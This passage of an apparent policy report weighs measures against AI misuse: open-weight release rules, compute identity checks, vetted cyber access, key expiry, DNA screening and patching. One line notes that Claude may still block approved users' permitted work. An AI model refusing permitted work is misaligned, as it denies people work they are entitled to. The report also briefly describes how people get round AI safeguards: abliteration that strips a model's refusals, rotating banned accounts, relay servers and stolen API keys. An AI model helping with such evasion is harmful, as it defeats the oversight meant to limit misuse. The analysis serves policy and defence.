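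The signatories accept that nobody can recall released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need equally good models that they can adapt and run themselves. Open weights also let outside researchers look for flaws that a closed developer might miss or hide. If everyone relied on a few closed models, a failure in one of them could affect a large part of the economy. Nvidia added that defenders without such models are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

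Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered on 27 July that his company had never called for a ban. He considers open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate businesses.

He disagreed, however, that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants safety tests to be mandatory before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker models such as those from startups and universities.

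Both sides therefore oppose a general ban but disagree about what should happen when a model fails a test. If the developer can publish the weights anyway, the test only provides information. A rule against publishing after a failed test would amount to a ban for that model, which the signatories might see as one of the "premature restrictions" they warn against.

Hugging Face's experience partly supports the letter's argument about hacking. A provider can give verified security staff access to a less restricted closed model, as Anthropic does. Arranging this in advance would have solved Hugging Face's problem with refusals, but it would not have kept the stolen credentials in-house.

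The argument for openness is weaker in biology, because defence depends mostly on laboratories, factories and public health services. A sensible rule could therefore limit biological abilities more strictly than hacking abilities. Anthropic loses customers to open-weight models, while Nvidia sells the chips that run them and hosts sell access to them, so commercial interests don't settle the question.

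### European, American and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most developed rules. It frees developers of open-weight models from some paperwork, such as writing technical documentation for regulators. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test for serious risks and reduce them, whether or not the weights are open.

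The Act is much weaker against people who later alter a model. The European Commission's guidance treats them as a new developer only if the alteration used more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. Abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, takes almost none, so someone who abliterates a model and uploads the result would not take on the developer's duties.

The United States had no general federal rule on releasing weights in 2026, though Amodei wrote that the administration had been moving towards mandatory safety tests. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans but not to get official approval before release. After the break-in at Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed requiring a "kill switch" in AI models, and the administration considered sanctions on Chinese developers it accused of stealing American technology,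 according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). A kill switch could work for a closed model, but a user running downloaded weights could take the computer offline or remove the switch.

China regulates AI services more strictly than model releases. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, and the government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site. For weight releases, Tse and colleagues cite advice from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards body, that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define forbidden uses and clarify who is responsible for security.

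Each of these governments can punish companies within its reach, but anyone in the world can download weights published anywhere. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 came from China, so an American rule on releases would mainly restrict models that were already weaker. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that some American companies were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese companies were training their open-weight models to be better at hacking tasks.

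The US government has more influence over distribution because Hugging Face is an American company. It could order the site to remove a Chinese model, which would make the model harder for many people to get. But ModelScope could still offer it, and people who had already downloaded it could share their copies, as Civitai's users did.

Amodei concluded that safety tests would have to be global to work and that China's government would have to agree to them. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would also suffer from an engineered pandemic. An agreement on hacking would be harder, since the US and Chinese governments use hackers against each other. Either agreement would cover only future releases. People around the world already have copies of GLM-5.3, including versions with its refusals removed, and no later rule can take those copies back.

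## Can checks on computing power, customers and targets do what monitoring cannot?

An operation that no AI company can watch still needs things that other people control. CopyCop had to find servers for its models and an audience for its articles. A hacker needs a flaw that the victim hasn't fixed, and someone who wants to build a virus from scratch needs DNA. A company that rents out servers or makes DNA can turn a customer away without knowing which AI model the customer uses.

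### Identity checks for cloud customers

Banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account and report suspicious activity afterwards. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar check for companies that rent out AI chips. These companies would record who each customer was and who ultimately owned it, and tell the government about any that fitted a high-risk profile. They could do this without reading customers' data, because they already count chip-hours for billing.

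Egan and Heim wanted to find people training dangerous new models rather than people misusing existing ones. They suggested starting with customers who use as much computing power as OpenAI needed to train GPT-4, an estimated $50 million worth. They left out the computing power used to run finished models. They accepted that some smaller models already raised concerns about weapons and hacking, but thought that setting a threshold low enough to include them would produce too much information to be useful.

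The US Commerce Department proposed a broader check in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, however little they rented, and to make foreign resellers do the same. Companies with good safeguards of their own could have applied for an exemption. The department wanted to address a form of displacement in which foreign hackers rented American servers, attacked from them and quickly moved to new ones, often through resellers who kept no record of the hackers' identities.

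A verified name would have given investigators somewhere to start after an attack, but the cloud company couldn't have learned from it what the customer was doing with the server. Some companies and experts had also told the department that skilled hackers would avoid the checks.

The department never finished the rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) still listed no final version in February 2026. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the part on training large models. The identity checks come from an order he signed in 2021, and the national emergency that supports it runs until April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The government could therefore still revive the checks.

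The US government has extended its export controls to cover some remote access to AI chips. American law already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but the government had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company could rent access abroad to chips it wasn't allowed to buy. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

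Chip suppliers must also ask foreign data centres whether they serve such companies, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). This kind of know-your-customer check concerns the customer's nationality and the size of the order, so a small American fraud ring and a large Russian one could both rent a server without triggering it.

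### How much computing power does misuse need?

At half a byte each, GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters take up about 377 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so one server can hold the model with room left for working memory. Eight chips are about 1% of the new rule's limit. The largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max would need three of these servers, including working memory, or about 3% of the limit.

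At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, running GLM-5.3 costs $24 an hour, or about $4,000 a week. At that rate, a customer would take more than 200 years to spend the $50 million it cost to train GPT-4. Any threshold meant for people who train frontier models will therefore miss people who only run them.

An identity check without a threshold would cover more of them, including anyone who rents a server from an American company in their own name. It would also cover ordinary servers used by hackers. According to Anthropic, one French-speaking ShinyHunters member used ten Amazon cloud servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. That work didn't need AI chips, so a rule about AI chips would not have covered it.

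But an identity check would still miss people who run a small model on a home computer or rent from a foreign company. CopyCop, which had money from Russian military intelligence, could have rented servers in a country without such checks. An identity check would also miss intruders who hijack cloud accounts, as in the cases that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes. The cloud company may have verified the account's owner, but the owner is the victim. When UNC6508, a group of suspected Chinese spies, ran models on computers it had broken into, the cloud company's records would have shown a real customer.

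Cloud companies would do better against intruders by looking at how a customer's usage changes. In several cases Mandiant handled, the victims had never switched on AI services before the intruders did. A cloud company could hold the first large AI bill on such an account until the owner confirms it, which would mean a phone call for honest customers. This check would not help at a research institution that already uses a lot of computing power.

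The export rule may still affect misuse indirectly, because it also covers computing power that companies use to train models for Chinese customers. Like measures against distillation, it could weaken Chinese developers' next open-weight releases. But the bureau had previously asked Congress for this authority, so companies may challenge the rule in court.

### What do identity checks cost?

The libertarian Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* uses banking as a warning. In one year, American banks spent $59 billion to comply with reporting rules and filed 28 million reports, which led to 275 investigations by the tax agency. That count understates the benefit, because other agencies use the reports too and the reporting keeps some criminals away from banks. But people learned to split large deposits into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Someone renting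 computing power could split orders between companies in the same way.

Checking only foreign customers doesn't solve the privacy problem, because a cloud company still has to ask its American customers for proof that they are American. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, pointed this out in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. The 2024 draft rule would have required companies to keep foreign customers' payment details and a record of each time those customers connected. The group also argued that parts of the rule conflicted with American and European privacy law.

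These costs would fall on millions of honest customers, while determined criminals could rent abroad. A light check on customers who rent whole AI servers is easier to justify, since there are far fewer of them and many already sign contracts. Even that check would mostly help police identify people after the harm was done, and it would work much better if other countries adopted it too.

### Vetted access to the strongest models

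OpenAI and Anthropic check some of their customers closely. Their strongest models refuse a lot of hacking work for ordinary users, but security professionals can apply for access with fewer refusals.

OpenAI launched its trusted access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026 and by April planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, since defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. Applicants show a government ID. Since 1 September, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which is much harder to steal than a password. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and requires more of members before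 it relaxes newer models. The lower tier gets fewer refusals on some older models, but only the higher tier gets fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic began more cautiously with Project Glasswing, the scheme that gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It explained in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. It now lets more people in through three tiers:

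| Tier | Who can apply | Work allowed | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking flaws | Decision usually within two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks that test a client's or employer's defences | Up to 75 users; the two-week target is slipping |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; reviewed with the US government |

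A rejected applicant can still download GLM-5.3, but vetting lets a company keep strict safeguards for unvetted users without blocking defenders' work. Strict safeguards made Zhipu give up on copying Fable's hacking skills. Vetting also makes a ban harder to escape. The man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts would have needed 29 convincing identities to do the same with vetted accounts.

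Most misuse in the companies' reports involves ordinary accounts and older models, which these programmes don't cover. An AI company could demand ID from every customer, but that would make intermediaries more valuable. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* that thousands of relay servers already help users in China hide from American AI companies. Criminals have also passed identity checks. North Korean IT workers, for example, used stolen American identities to get jobs at American companies.

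Vetting takes honest researchers' time and some of their privacy. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks individuals for a photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and generally requires members to let the company keep their data. Individuals can't get beyond the lowest tier, whatever their experience. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic also warns that Claude may still block approved users' permitted work.

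The Cato Institute also warns that stolen records of security work could give a thief a list of targets, because they show which companies are testing which systems and where the weak points are. It adds that researchers who dislike being watched may move to open-weight models, which would reduce what AI companies can see. Even so, the institute accepts identity checks for early access to the most capable systems. Limiting checks to such access seems right, because few people need it and the alternative is usually no access at all. In June, when a government order took Fable and Mythos offline altogether, security experts protested that this would help America's adversaries, the Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported.

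### Cancelling leaked keys

People who use stolen access need keys that still work. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties found keys in public software packages, and the ShinyHunters member found passwords and keys in phone apps. Defenders can run the same searches. GitHub, for example, scans published code for strings that look like API keys and tells the companies that issued them, so that they can cancel the keys.

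But defenders have to act before thieves do. The ShinyHunters member's software checked each find and immediately sent it to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types. Defenders can beat thieves more often if keys expire automatically. The number of working stolen keys is roughly the number stolen each week multiplied by the number of weeks each one works. If thieves steal 1,000 keys a week and each works for ten weeks, they have about 10,000 working keys at any time. If every key expired within a week, they would have at most about 1,000, even if they stole just as many.

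Anthropic already requires members of its vetting programme to replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will bar long-lived keys even in the lowest tier and require temporary credentials instead. The ShinyHunters affiliate who used one stolen key for about three weeks would have lost it within a week if all Anthropic's customers had followed the seven-day rule.

Extending the rule to everyone would force many small companies to rebuild software that relies on a fixed key. It also wouldn't stop an intruder who controls a whole cloud account and can create new keys. Still, it is one of the easier measures to adopt, because AI companies don't need a new law or a competitor's help. Some thieves would move to open-weight models, as other banned users do, but those who wanted a closed model would have to pay more for it.

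### Why defences at the target don't depend on the model

A ban affects only people who had an account, while a defence at the target also affects people who have always run their own models. In the earlier example of a weaker substitute, 43% of the harm remains after a ban. If a defence at the target also stops half of the attempts, about 22% remains. The same defence halves the harm from an operator who never used a monitored service.

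These defences exist only where an operation has to go through something that others control, such as a DNA company or a social platform. Someone who makes child abuse images on a home computer and keeps them there does not have to go through any such company or platform.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check that anyone ordering a matching sequence has a good reason. The order looks the same whether the buyer planned the work with Claude, a self-hosted model or a textbook.

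Many large DNA companies screen orders voluntarily. A 2024 American framework required scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, and also covered makers of machines that produce DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. His AI Action Plan that July called for stronger screening and customer checks, again for institutions with federal funding. A privately funded buyer could still look for a company that didn't screen.

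Tests have found serious gaps in the screening of synthetic DNA orders. In an experiment that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 companies filled disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software had missed AI-redesigned versions of toxins. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

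Both experiments show that screening can fail, but the second also shows that companies can improve it once someone finds a gap. They can do this even after a dangerous model's weights are public. Screening would be much more valuable if every supplier had to do it, because a buyer needs only one that doesn't. It is a strong barrier to some biological projects, but it doesn't hinder a buyer who already has a natural sample of the pathogen and so doesn't need to order its DNA.

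### Removing fake networks

X could close the accounts on its platform behind GTG-54002, which Anthropic had no power to do. X could also have closed the network that attacked the president of the Philippines and kept posting on X after OpenAI banned it. Platforms look for accounts that share devices, post in unison or hide who runs them, and these signs don't depend on which person or AI model wrote the posts.

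Meta removed more than 200 networks of fake accounts between 2017 and the end of 2022. In early 2025 it reported removing another from Romania, with 658 Facebook accounts, before it had built a real audience. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks from fake accounts and other manipulation of their services. It does not require them to remove every fake network, and smaller platforms have lighter duties.

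Removing social media accounts has much the same weakness as banning AI accounts, because operators can register new ones. Meta has described Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitates real news sites, as unusually persistent in returning. But operators lose more from a removal than from an AI ban, because a new social media account has no followers, while a new AI account works as well as the old one immediately. Platforms can also measure the result, because they know how many people saw the posts.

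Removing fake accounts would do less against CopyCop, whose most successful stories spread through real influencers. Platforms can warn those influencers' followers that a story is false, but closing a real person's account for repeating it is a much more serious step.

### Fixing software faster

GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox worked only against people who hadn't yet received a fix that Mozilla had already published. If half of the remaining users install an update every *h* days, and an attacker needs *a* days to turn the published fix into an attack, the share of users still exposed when the attack is ready is

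2^(−*a*/*h*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs two days and that half of the users who have not yet updated do so every four days. When the attack is ready, 71% of users are still exposed. If a ban pushes the attacker onto a weaker model that needs four days, 50% are exposed. If the attacker keeps the stronger model but half of the remaining users update every day, 25% are exposed. With both the ban and the faster updates, 6% are. Faster updates also protect users from attackers whom no company can ban.

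The formula applies only to flaws that have a fix, so it doesn't cover zero-days or phishing, where the attacker persuades someone to hand over a password. Some organisations also can't update quickly, such as hospitals that may have to switch off equipment to do it.

The AI industry now argues for a much larger effort. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, as the letter is titled, predicts that attacks will become more common as "models around the world become increasingly capable". It doesn't suggest that the signatories could prevent this by policing their own users.

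The letter asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first, and to put other protections around systems it can't update without stopping an essential service. It asks governments to pay for the defence of hospitals and water companies, and AI companies to give defenders money, training and access to models. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* noted that the letter names no amounts. Some signatories sell AI security tools and would profit from some of what they recommend. But the letter's main advice is to fix known weaknesses quickly, which security experts recommended long before AI.

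Some of this work has begun. By April, OpenAI's Codex Security tool had helped fix more than 3,000 critical or high-severity flaws. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source software. These figures measure effort, and nobody knows how many attacks the fixes prevented.

Finding more flaws also creates more work for the people who must record and fix them. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* warns that public databases of software flaws are under severe strain and that the US civilian cybersecurity agency has lost staff. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to build in security and give people a way to report flaws, but enforcement starts only in 2027. For now, an organisation with few technical staff may receive more fixes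 than it can install.

### Comparing the measures

The table includes information sharing and the rules on releasing and hosting models, as well as the measures above.

| Measure | Destinations it reaches | Who must act | Main cost | Evidence that it reduces misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-level monitoring | The provider's own service, including stolen access and resellers | Each provider | Staff; wrongful bans | Good for exposing operations, weak for ending them |
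| Sharing information | Rival providers that take part | Competing companies | Errors that spread; privacy | A few individual cases |
| Tests and filtering before release | Every destination, but only for new models | Developers, including Chinese ones | Delays; fewer open models | Laboratory results for biology, little for hacking |
| Monitoring by inference hosts | Inference hosts | Hosts, probably under new laws | Customers' privacy | Very little |
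| Identity checks for cloud customers | Servers rented in the user's own name | Cloud companies in many countries | Documents from many honest customers | None for AI; disputed for banks |
| Vetted access | The strongest closed models | OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals | Delays and lost privacy for researchers | Indirect |
| Cancelling leaked keys | Stolen access and resellers who rely on it | Providers, code-sharing sites and customers | Some rebuilding of software | Plausible; outages at Jet Night, no overall figures |
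| Screening DNA orders | Every destination, if the work needs ordered DNA | DNA companies and governments | Small delays for laboratories | Tests show gaps that companies can fix |
| Removing fake networks | Every destination | Social platforms | Wrongful removals | Many removals; some networks return |
| Fixing software faster | Every destination | Software makers and their users | High for hospitals and other old systems | Strong for known flaws, none for phishing |

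Measures that work whichever model a misuser switches to each address one kind of harm, while an AI company's monitoring addresses many. If a company cut its investigators to pay for software fixes, it would protect some hospitals from hacking but stop finding fake dating apps and surveillance platforms, which rarely depend on a software flaw.

Investigators can also make the other measures work better. Anthropic's list of the GTG-54002 sites showed platforms which accounts to examine, and a provider that sees hackers planning to use a particular flaw can urge the software's maker to fix it quickly. A company that bans a user without passing on the web addresses, target names or flaws it found wastes the part of its work that would still be useful after the user moved to another model.
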